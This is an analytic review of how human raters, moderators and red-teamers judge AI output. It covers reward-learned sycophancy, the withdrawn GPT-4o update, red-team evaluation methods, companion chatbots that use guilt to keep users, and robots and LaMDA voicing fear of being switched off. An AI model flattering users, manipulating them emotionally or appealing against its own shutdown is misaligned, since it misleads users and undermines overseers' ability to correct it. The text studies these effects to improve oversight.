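For example, suppose a model can agree with the user in ten equally likely ways. Raters prefer nine of them to the correction 55% of the time, but the tenth is so plainly dangerous that they reject it 95% of the time. The log-odds average about −0.11, in favour of the correction. With weak optimisation (β = 4), the share of answers that agree with the user falls from 20% to 19.9%. With strong optimisation (β = 0.25), it rises to 33%, because the model drops the dangerous answer and produces more of the other nine.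 A developer who tested only weak optimisation would conclude that the ratings were safe to use.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. The researchers then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the final answer more sycophantic on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

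That confirms the step from reward to behaviour. The earlier step, from raters to reward, is still theoretical in their paper, because they measured the reward models but not the people whose choices trained them.

### Whether raters reward the wrong kind of agreement

An answer should agree with a user who says that antibiotics don't work on colds. To find out how much of raters' preference for agreement is harmless in this way, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues re-examined three public datasets of answers compared by people in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. On a validation set of 299 answers, the model's labels matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

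The table shows how often reviewers chose the more validating answer minus how often they chose the less validating one, in percentage points. HH-RLHF is a set of comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, and Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
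| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three sets. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more validating answer about 59% of the time in the first two sets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference involved valid claims, where agreeing was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that raters like flattery and so teach models to flatter.

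The problem isn't solved, because the Arena data show a 23-point gap for invalid claims about morals and relationships. Someone who wrongly claims that his sister deserved to be shouted at seems to vote for the answer that takes his side. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could still learn that agreement in general earns reward. They didn't train any models on the human comparisons, so they can't say whether this happens.

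Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake. The Arena figure fits this, since Arena voters judge answers to their own questions. But the support is weak because the three sets also differ in their topics, models and instructions. No one has yet compared prompt writers with independent raters on the same answers.

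### What training for warmth can cost

Raters' liking for warmth would matter less if warm models were just as accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether they are in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told a model to rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models to imitate the warm replies and compared each with its original on questions with checkable answers. No raters chose between answers and the researchers didn't use RLHF, so the study shows the harm that optimising for warmth can do, whatever the reason for doing it.

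The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 8.6 points higher on medical questions. The average gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. All but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the increase in errors.

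Ibrahim and colleagues then trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth, rather than retraining itself, caused the warm models' extra errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They trained three models on a larger sample from the same source and included a version trained on the replies in their original tone. That version lost about as much accuracy as the warm one, and sometimes more. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either version. They attribute the losses to the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short factual test questions.

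Model size may explain part of the disagreement, because small models seem to lose general ability more easily in retraining. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold version only on their three larger models, while two of the three models in the later study have about eight billion parameters.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues avoids much of the mismatch. They had a model answer the same 4,803 prompts either warmly throughout or in a tone suited to the subject, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the three models trained to be warm throughout scored 0.27, 0.22 and 0.55, compared with 0.42, 0.51 and 0.62 when trained on the varied tone. On mathematics and common misconceptions, the two versions scored within a few points of each other. Constant warmth therefore probably does make models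 worse, most clearly at staying honest under pressure, but the 7.4 points shouldn't be treated as the standard effect of making a model friendly.

### Whether strained raters choose differently

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters' liking for warmth may vary with the state they are in when they choose. They hypothesize that people who work under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort, especially when the user is in distress. This hypothesis is untested. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and it doesn't show that strain changed anyone's preference ratings.

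Their formula adds the rater's state, *s*, to the usual one:

P(A preferred to B in state *s*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A, *s*) − r(B, *s*)))

A strained rater can value the same answer more than a rested one does. The reward model receives the raters' choices but no information about their states, so it learns an average of their preferences across whatever states they were in.

Suppose 45% of raters prefer the validating answer when rested and 65% when strained, and 40% of the labels come from strained raters. (These numbers are invented.) The average is

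0.60 × 45% + 0.40 × 65% = 53%.

Most of the labels favour the validating answer, even though most rested raters prefer the other one. Collecting more labels makes this worse, because the chance that the validating answer wins a majority rises from about 69% with 100 independent labels to about 97% with 1,000. The validating answer's reward minus the other's is −0.20 with rested raters' labels alone and +0.12 with all the labels. If β is 0.25, training on all the labels makes the odds of the validating answer about 3.6 times what they would be with rested raters' labels alone.

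Ordinary tiredness wouldn't have this effect if it only made raters careless. If the strained raters had chosen at random, the average would have been 47%, and the majority would still have matched the rested raters' view. The hypothesis therefore holds only if strain pushes choices in a particular direction, and existing studies of rater drift don't show that it does.

Two studies show that the same person's ratings can change over time. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts and found that they increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, while their agreement with each other fell. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) used records from 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 images. Average accuracy was about 95%, but one worker was nearly perfect for about the first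 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Both results look more like inattention than a growing preference for comfort.

If strain does shift preferences, the usual quality checks could miss the change. Companies can compare each rater with colleagues, but colleagues who share a schedule and the same difficult batches may have shifted together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200. If judgements within a group correlate at 0.1, the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the 53% estimate, but an analyst who counts every label as independent will be much too sure of it.

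The formula also does not show which state produces the better judgement. A rater who has read many messages from desperate people may have learned something about what those people need. The rested majority's choice is the right standard only if the written criteria or an outside expert support it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings and expert impressions conflicted over an update that OpenAI had to withdraw in 2025. The company released the update, a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company responded by changing the model's standing instructions by 27 April, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

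The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it also says that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes as a whole weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

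Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The automated tests generally looked good too, although none of the tests that counted towards the release measured sycophancy. The expert testers who felt that something was off never explicitly named sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' unease, which it later described as "the wrong call".

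A thumbs-up is a quick reaction based on feeling, and so is a tester's unease. The clicks recorded whether people liked an answer when they read it, which is weak evidence of whether it was good for them. The testers were experienced model designers who knew the company's written standards for behaviour and had spent a lot of time with the model, so their unease was probably a reaction to a real departure from those standards.

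This supports only a limited lesson. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that a company checks something like hundreds of signals before a release, and describes how hard it is to work out what is wrong with an odd model. OpenAI hasn't reported how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, so nobody can say how much weight a vague warning deserves. Outsiders also can't tell how much the clicks contributed, because the update changed how the model used memory and recent data too, and the company gave only an early assessment of the combination. OpenAI did promise to test for sycophancy before release, and to block future releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

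### Choices for the person commissioning ratings

The simplest change is to score accuracy and tone separately, as already suggested for the health chatbot. The developer can then use tone only to choose between answers that are accurate enough.

Asking reviewers to score warmth and accuracy separately doesn't guarantee that the two judgements are independent. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed more factual errors when an answer sounded assertive, and warmth could affect accuracy scores in the same way. Where the facts matter most, it is safer to have different people score accuracy. They can check the claims against a reference and, if possible, work from a plain list of the claims instead of the full answer.

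The tone score also needs a careful definition. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with another model as the judge, using criteria that either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. Some of the criteria defined supportiveness as validating the user's views. Training with the criteria that emphasised these values led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 36.9% for the criteria that played them down. The team had picked values likely to cause trouble, so the difference isn't typical. A rating form can avoid the problem with separate questions about whether the answer acknowledges the user's feelings and whether it endorses a false belief.

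Scoring accuracy alone would create a different problem. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models in simulated conversations in which the user keeps pushing for a preferred answer. A model scored each conversation separately for sycophancy and for whether the replies recognised what the user was going through. Models told to put accuracy first gave in less often but became cold and dismissive, so the sycophancy score alone would have shown only the improvement.

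Separate scores also let a developer see which behaviours raise the reward. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each named behaviour its own weight and is fitted to an AI model's preferences. Sycophancy had a positive weight, although the principles guiding those preferences discouraged it. The researchers could then fit a second version in which undesirable behaviours could not raise the reward. An ordinary reward model might have contained the same preference without anyone noticing.

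The next choice is who rates the answers. If Shapira and colleagues' conjecture is right, raters who didn't write the prompt will be less likely to share its writer's mistake and reward an answer that repeats it. But the writer knows best what the question meant and whether the reply felt kind. A reasonable compromise is to have prompt writers score tone and independent raters score accuracy. It would also be worth having both groups score a sample of answers on both tone and accuracy, to test the conjecture.

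The organiser should also avoid dropping raters just because they disagree with the majority, because those raters may be the ones whose judgement hasn't shifted with everyone else's. Screening can change the results considerably. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed raters who gave inconsistent scores to equivalent requests, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. Having raters repeat a few comparisons at different times is a better check than agreement with other raters, because it shows whether a rater's own choices have changed.

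To find out whether working conditions affect ratings, the organiser has to record them. A useful log would include an anonymous code for each rater, the time of each choice, breaks, hours worked, and how much distressing material the rater had recently seen. The organiser should also record any change to the instructions or to the models being compared, since either could be mistaken for a change in the raters. The organiser should tell raters what the log contains and that nobody will use it to set their pay, or they may hide how tired they are.

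A log alone can't separate the effect of strain from that of different questions arriving at different times. To separate them, the organiser can choose a set of comparisons in advance and randomly assign each rater to see them early or late in a shift. If the true rates were 45% and 65%, about 95 independent choices in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A 5-point difference would take about 1,600 in each, and more if the choices are clustered by rater or question. The test changes only the order of the raters' existing work, so nobody has to read extra distressing material.

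## Repeated exposure to harmful material: content moderators and red-teamers

Content moderators, who decide which posts may stay on an online platform, are the largest group of reviewers who read or watch disturbing material every working day. Their work is similar enough to red-teaming to be a useful guide, and researchers have studied them for longer than red-teamers. Most of that research measures how moderators feel, and much less of it measures how well they judge. The idea that strain shifts preference ratings remains untested.

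### Why repeated claims seem truer

People tend to rate a statement as more true if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake this ease, called fluency, for a sign of truth. Another theory is that repetition strengthens the links between the ideas in a statement, so they seem to belong together.

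In both theories, familiarity causes the effect. It can occur without fear, disgust or pity, and even plain trivia questions produce it. It therefore isn't emotional distortion, and keeping reviewers calm wouldn't prevent it. But in practice it is easy to confuse with emotional distortion, because a reviewer who reads the same hateful lie every day may find it both upsetting and familiar.

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants, nearly all of them in Europe and North America. After correcting for small studies that report large effects, they estimated that repetition makes a statement seem truer by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. For news headlines the effect was 0.17, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.34. The effect also appears in people who know the relevant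 facts and in people paid to be accurate.

### Two experiments with professional moderators

Moderators might be an exception, since judging content is their job. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 199 employees of TaskUs, a company that moderates content for large technology firms. Most were in India or the Philippines, and they took part during their shifts. Each moderator first rated how interesting they found 16 COVID-19 headlines, half true and half false. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of the same 16 headlines and 32 new ones.

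The moderators judged new headlines true 45.3% of the time and headlines they had seen before true 48.5% of the time, a relative increase of 7.1%. The paper's abstract presents the 7.1% as an increase in belief in false claims, but the figure covers true and false headlines together, and repetition affected both by about the same amount. A single earlier reading made the moderators more likely to call a headline true, but did not clearly change how well they told true headlines from false ones.

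The harm this does depends on which claims are repeated. Half of the headlines in the experiment were true, so much of the extra belief was correct. In a queue of suspected misinformation, most repeated claims are false, so the same increase in belief would mostly produce mistakes.

In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned 239 other TaskUs moderators to start by rating either how accurate headlines were or, as before, how interesting they were. Among those who rated interest, repeated false headlines again seemed slightly more accurate than new ones, by 0.09 points on a six-point scale. The effect disappeared among those who rated accuracy first. The groups differed by 0.15 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.28, so rating accuracy first may have removed the whole effect or only part of it.

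Fifty moderators dropped out of that experiment, and the researchers couldn't tell which group the dropouts had been in. But the result is more believable because Lin and colleagues had already found the same pattern, with much narrower margins of error, in 997 members of the public in India and 1,184 in the Philippines.

Both moderator experiments measured one extra exposure within a single session, so they can't show what months of moderation do. In the pooled studies, the effect of repetition was much smaller when people judged truth at the first reading (0.10) than when they did an irrelevant task (0.42), but Ye and colleagues report that this benefit seems to fade after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference, but cues that a particular statement was false made repeated statements seem less true than new ones, on average. So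 if a model invents the same drug interaction in forty transcripts, a red-teamer is probably safest looking it up the first time and keeping a note of the answer.

### Moderators who came to believe what they reviewed

Owen (2019) summarised the journalist Casey Newton's investigation of contract workers who moderated Facebook in the United States. One former moderator had begun to question aspects of the Holocaust, and another no longer believed that 9/11 was a terrorist attack. After the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, moderators were horrified at first, but as conspiracy posts accumulated, some started to doubt that the survivors had been there. Kate Starbird, who studies online disinformation, described a similar pull on her own research team.

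These accounts are testimony, so they give good reason to investigate but can't show how common such changes are or what the same people would have believed in a different job. The posts weren't the only influence. One auditor walked the floor promoting the idea that the Earth is flat, and a quality assurance manager was reportedly trying to recruit colleagues to the same belief. Familiarity is also a weak explanation for all this, since repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable.

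### Harsher, more lenient or neither

Reviewers of harmful material also have to judge how bad it is, and repetition can affect that judgment through emotion. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron sent 607 American online workers text messages with headlines about corporate wrongdoing over 15 days. On the sixteenth day, participants rated both the false headlines they had received and new false ones. The familiar headlines seemed truer (51.1 against 47.3 on a 100-point scale), but the acts they described seemed slightly less unethical (79.4 against 80.9).

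People felt less angry about the familiar wrongdoings, and in the study's statistical model the drop in anger accounted for about two thirds of the difference. Each further repetition had less effect than the one before. By the same model, someone who had seen a headline 16 times would rate the act about 2.2 points less unethical than someone seeing it for the first time.

That change is small, but it happens because a feeling has faded, which is the reverse of most of the cases so far. If the criteria treat the number of previous readings as irrelevant, a reviewer can therefore distort a severity score by feeling too little as well as too much. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 people that found the same leniency. Instructing participants to base their judgements on reason instead of emotion eliminated it. Reviewers may therefore avoid this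 leniency by relying less on anger when they score.

Other studies have had different results. *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025) put 2,622 Germans and Americans in the role of a moderator and showed each of them eight invented posts. Participants found the posts after the first less hateful, yet were more willing to delete them. Perhaps they had nothing to compare the first post with, or perhaps they grew tired of the abuse and less patient with it. Exposure would have seemed to make people harsher if the study had asked only whether a post should come down, and more lenient if it had asked only how hateful the post was. People who said they had witnessed or suffered hate speech were no more likely than others to want sanctions.

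*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that participants who had witnessed toxic content online had 0.78 times the odds of rating a new comment as toxic, while those who had been targets of it had 1.48 times the odds. If a comment would otherwise divide people evenly, about 44% of witnesses and 60% of targets would rate it as toxic. Both findings are correlations, and people who spend a lot of time where toxic content is common may have been more tolerant to start with. Participants also described their past experiences only after rating the comments, which could have influenced their answers.

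*HateBuffer* (2025) suggests that exposure can numb some people and sensitise others. If so, reviewers' average judgement might barely change even as their individual judgements diverge. None of these studies could have detected that in working moderators, because none followed them for months and checked their decisions against known answers.

### Moderators' distress and moderators' mistakes

The harm to moderators' health is much better documented. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators working for an international contractor and a smaller American sample. In both groups of moderators, about 26% scored above the cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and between 42% and 49% scored above the cutoff for depression. In clinical interviews, the American moderators' PTSD symptoms were 1.5 standard deviations more severe than those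 of a comparison group of data labellers and technical support workers. The American sample had only 45 people, including the comparison group.

Hours of exposure alone didn't explain these results. Negative thinking, ongoing stress and avoidant coping predicted worse symptoms, at the time and three months later, and moderators who had a lower opinion of their workplace's culture were more depressed. Gauthier and colleagues didn't measure whether moderators with worse symptoms made worse decisions.

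Moderators also make mistakes because they are short of time. The University of Queensland (2025) described research by Tania Chatterjee on moderators in India, who have to assess around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or about one every 19 seconds if they take no breaks. To keep up, they often start with the items that take the least time, so harmful posts can stay online and harmless ones can disappear.

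The most upsetting items may not be the hardest to judge. TaskUs, a moderation company, reports in its own summary of interviews that moderators worry about having to rush through less severe content, which takes more interpretation, and that some prefer graphic content because it is easier to classify. The company has an interest in playing down the harm of graphic content, but *HateBuffer* mentions a similar preference among commercial moderators. So an organiser who found more errors after a difficult month would need to check whether the month had been distressing, rushed or full of borderline cases.

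### What red-teaming asks of people

Content moderators judge material that other people have posted, while red-teamers have to help produce it by imagining what a malicious user would want and playing that user until the model produces harmful output. They then document the result, rate how harmful it is and start again. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this "interactional labor" and give the example of adopting white supremacists' coded language to see whether a model will write racist material.

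Red-teamers know they are talking to a machine, but the work can still distress them. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew wasn't real. Pendse and colleagues review research and press accounts in which red-teamers report guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness. These reports show that the problem exists, but not how many red-teamers have it. In wellbeing questionnaires from Anthropic, people who red-teamed its models reported feeling positive about the tasks.

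In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse and colleagues look for ways of coping in professions with similar demands, including acting, mental health care and conflict photography. Their proposals are sensible, but they haven't tested them on red-teamers. One comes from content moderators, who try to keep an emotional distance from the material at work while preserving their normal reactions outside it. The paper notes that moderators seem to become numb naturally, as an adaptation.

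That adaptation could make a red-teamer less effective. Microsoft's red team uses discomfort to notice harms that nobody has listed, and a numb tester might miss them. But a tester who is less upset may read the rest of the transcript more carefully. An organisation that helps its red-teamers cope should want to know which of these effects it is having.

### Red-teamers from a stereotyped group

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured participants' distress before and after red-teaming. The 20 participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Others often look down on them and use the derogatory word *jibangdae* for their universities. For 45 minutes, the participants tried to make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini express that prejudice, often drawing on their own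 lives. One participant, a private tutor, had a model play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then mocks the tutor to a friend.

Distress rose by about 1.1 standard deviations, and participants' view of how others regard their group worsened. Their personal self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions serious enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 said the session was too short, and participants described a sense of agency from protecting others from harmful AI. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the distress came from the prejudice and how much from 45 minutes of difficult work. The researchers had screened out seven applicants with signs of trauma, so reactions might be worse without this screening.

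Participants judged whether their own attacks had worked. They made 82 attempts and counted 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as ambiguous. Those who were more sensitive to bias reported more successes (a correlation of 0.49). They may have been better at provoking the models, better at recognising subtle prejudice, or more willing to call an answer prejudiced. To separate these explanations, all participants would need to judge the same set of answers.

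In an earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite, members of the stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence of expertise gained from experience. That is reasonable, especially for remarks that sound polite to anyone who hasn't heard them many times. But a higher rating could also reflect a lower threshold for calling something harmful. The distinction matters less if the criteria define harm partly as the hurt a remark causes its targets, because their reaction is then part of what the review is meant to measure.

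### Instructions and definitions of harm

Red-team results can vary widely even when nobody's feelings are involved. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single sentence to more than 500 words. They then rewrote instructions from five real exercises, including the Korean one, to name different harms at different levels of detail. This produced 45 sets of instructions and 22,500 simulated attacks.

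Instructions that named either a broad area, such as physical harm, or one very specific harm led to more successful attacks than instructions that named something in between. Adding examples also led to more successful attacks, while defining harm explicitly led to fewer. In these simulations, AI models rather than people wrote the attacks, answered them and judged the answers. Language models are known to be sensitive to small changes in wording, so the size of the effects may not carry over to human red-teamers, even though the original instructions were written for people. Feffer and colleagues counted successful attacks and did not measure whether the judge was right, so the lower count with explicit definitions is no reason to leave definitions out.

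The same answers can produce different results depending on what counts as harm. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) reports that moderators in the early days of social media worked by the rule "Feel bad? Take it down". Red-teaming research has moved on from that rule, but often without a clear replacement. Of the 76 papers reviewed in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

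Wan and colleagues ran eight automated evaluators on the same answers from two older models. One of the researchers also labelled 1,040 of the answers by hand. The table shows the share of attacks that the human and two of the evaluators counted as successful.

| Who or what judged the answers | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
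| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer and OpenAI Moderation made it look more dangerous, though only the second difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The HarmBench classifier missed mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation, which checks the answer without the request, flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers. The 112 on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 that the human had labelled as successful attacks.

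Some of the disagreement among annotators came from two different questions: whether the model did what the attacker asked, and whether the result could hurt anyone. When an attacker asks for fake news and gets an obviously silly story about pirates, the model may have complied without producing anything harmful. Wan and colleagues required a plausible harmful consequence for fake news, but for weapons or hacking they counted any answer that gave steps, even if the steps wouldn't work. The annotator's knowledge mattered too, because someone who can tell whether a piece of code would run may accept an invented fact about an unfamiliar country.

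The human labels came from one person, so they can't show how much trained red-teamers would disagree with each other, and nobody recorded how the work affected that person's mood. Kim and colleagues measured distress carefully but had no independent check on the verdicts. To find out whether distress makes red-teamers less accurate, researchers would need to measure distress and accuracy in the same people, using transcripts with known faults and a fixed definition of harm. They would also need a comparison group doing equally demanding work on material that isn't upsetting, or they might mistake ordinary fatigue for the effect of distress.

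## When the system under review arouses sympathy

A red-teamer who spends an afternoon bullying a chatbot may feel sorry for it, which could matter if the next decision is whether to restrict, retrain or switch it off. The experiments on this used students and online volunteers, so they apply to reviewers only by analogy. Most of them also measured people's feelings or how long they hesitated, rather than what they decided. The only direct evidence from a professional reviewer comes from Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who concluded in 2022 that the chatbot he was testing was sentient.

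### Switching off a robot that objects

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested whether people would actually switch off a robot. The 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a humanoid robot called Nao, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept strictly to the task with others. An experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half of the sessions, the robot begged them not to, saying it was scared.

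| | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who left it on | 13 of 43 | 1 of 42 |
| Average delay before switching off, after a friendly conversation | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Average delay before switching off, after a task-focused conversation | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

The robot's objection raised the share of people who left it on by about 28 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points. Of the 14 people who left it on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will.

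The friendly conversation had no significant effect on whether people switched the robot off, though the researchers had expected it to make them more reluctant. When the robot objected, people hesitated longest after the task-focused conversation. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people found it harder to make sense of an outburst of fear from a machine that had shown no personality until then. People liked the friendly robot better, and liking it went with more stress afterwards but didn't make them wait longer.

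Delay is therefore a doubtful measure of sympathy, because people may just have been puzzled. The standard deviation in the slowest group was 15.4 seconds, more than the group's average, so a few very slow people may account for much of the difference.

Leaving the robot on wasn't an error either, because it did no harm and nobody had given the participants a reason to switch the robot off. The plea also combined a request with an expression of fear. To find out how much the fear added, the researchers would have needed a version in which the robot asked in a flat tone to stay on.

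In an earlier experiment, reported in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with a cat-like robot. The instructions warned that switching the robot off would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter told them to switch it off, the robot started begging to stay on. All 38 people in the analysis switched it off. Those whose robot had been agreeable and given good advice took 34.5 seconds on average, compared with 11.8 seconds for those whose robot had been disagreeable and given bad advice. Because every robot begged, the experiment shows how the robot's earlier behaviour affected the delay, but not how the begging affected it.

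According to the paper, the experimenter had left the room and participants were free to leave the robot on, although Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* describes a watching scientist forcing them to comply. They had still received an instruction, whereas Horstmann's participants had heard something closer to an offer. This may explain why none of the instructed participants refused, although the robots and the tasks also differed. If so, a reviewer whose criteria require suspension above a certain error rate should be less open to a plea than one who has to decide whether suspension "seems best".

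In Horstmann's experiment, the objection delayed people who had few negative feelings about robots but did not detectably delay those who had many. An organiser who picks reviewers for their enthusiasm about AI may therefore select the people most open to this kind of appeal.

### Sad shutdowns, sorry chatbots and needy goodbyes

*It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) measured only feelings. Forty students sorted screws while an industrial robot arm moved as if it were watching them. They then pressed its power switch. For half of them, the motors cut out abruptly, as they normally do; for the other half, the arm slowly folded up first. Seventeen of the 20 who saw the abrupt shutdown described it in negative terms, often as a death, compared with three of the 20 who saw the gentle one. They had already pressed the switch, so these feelings couldn't have changed that decision, though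 they might affect a later one.

A system that has just failed is closer to what reviewers deal with. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, had 244 people label 20 pictures with a chatbot that got the first 12 right and the last eight wrong. It then blamed dust, poor cooling and long working hours, either in flat statements or with expressions of sadness and self-blame. People who saw the emotional version felt more sympathy (4.8 against 3.3 on a seven-point scale) and sent more comforting messages. They also said they were slightly more willing to help the chatbot when it was in trouble (4.1 against 3.8 on a five-point scale). Nobody had to decide, as a reviewer would, whether to keep using a chatbot that had just made eight mistakes in a row.

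Some companies already use emotional appeals to keep customers. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 goodbyes to each of six companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or sources of support. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used tactics such as guilt, neediness or a hint of something the user would miss, while none of the replies from the sixth, a wellness app, did.

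The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a similar chatbot for 15 minutes and varied how it answered their goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. They stayed for 42 seconds if the reply was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" They stayed longest, 98 seconds, when the chatbot said it had one more thing to say before they went.

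These are delays, and sympathy doesn't seem to be the cause. Guilt explained none of the extra engagement, while curiosity and anger explained some of it. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving. Another experiment asked people who had only read one of the replies whether they would stop using such an app. The needy reply raised their average intention to stop from 46 to 70 out of 100. An open plea can evidently turn people against a system, so an organiser shouldn't assume that sympathy will always make a review more lenient.

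### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In late 2021 he began testing LaMDA, the company's system for building chatbots, for discriminatory or hateful language. Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022) gives bias against particular religions as an example. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) reports that he was discussing religion with the chatbot when he noticed it mentioning its rights and personhood, and decided to press further. He told Tiku that he had concluded, as a priest, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to run experiments to prove it.

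In April 2022 Lemoine sent Google executives a document titled *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), mostly an interview that he and a collaborator had conducted with the chatbot. Near the start, he tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks if that's true. It answers that it is. Later answers describe loneliness, daily meditation and a fear of being turned off, which would be "exactly like death". Lemoine explains that the conversation is meant to convince more engineers that LaMDA is a person, and promises to do everything he can to make sure others treat it well.

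Lemoine considered that he might be wrong. He asked LaMDA whether he was just projecting, and pointed out that it had claimed experiences it couldn't have had, such as being in a classroom. LaMDA answered that it was trying to empathise. In the public version of the interview, Lemoine added that he had joined several chat sessions together and edited some of the questions, but none of LaMDA's answers.

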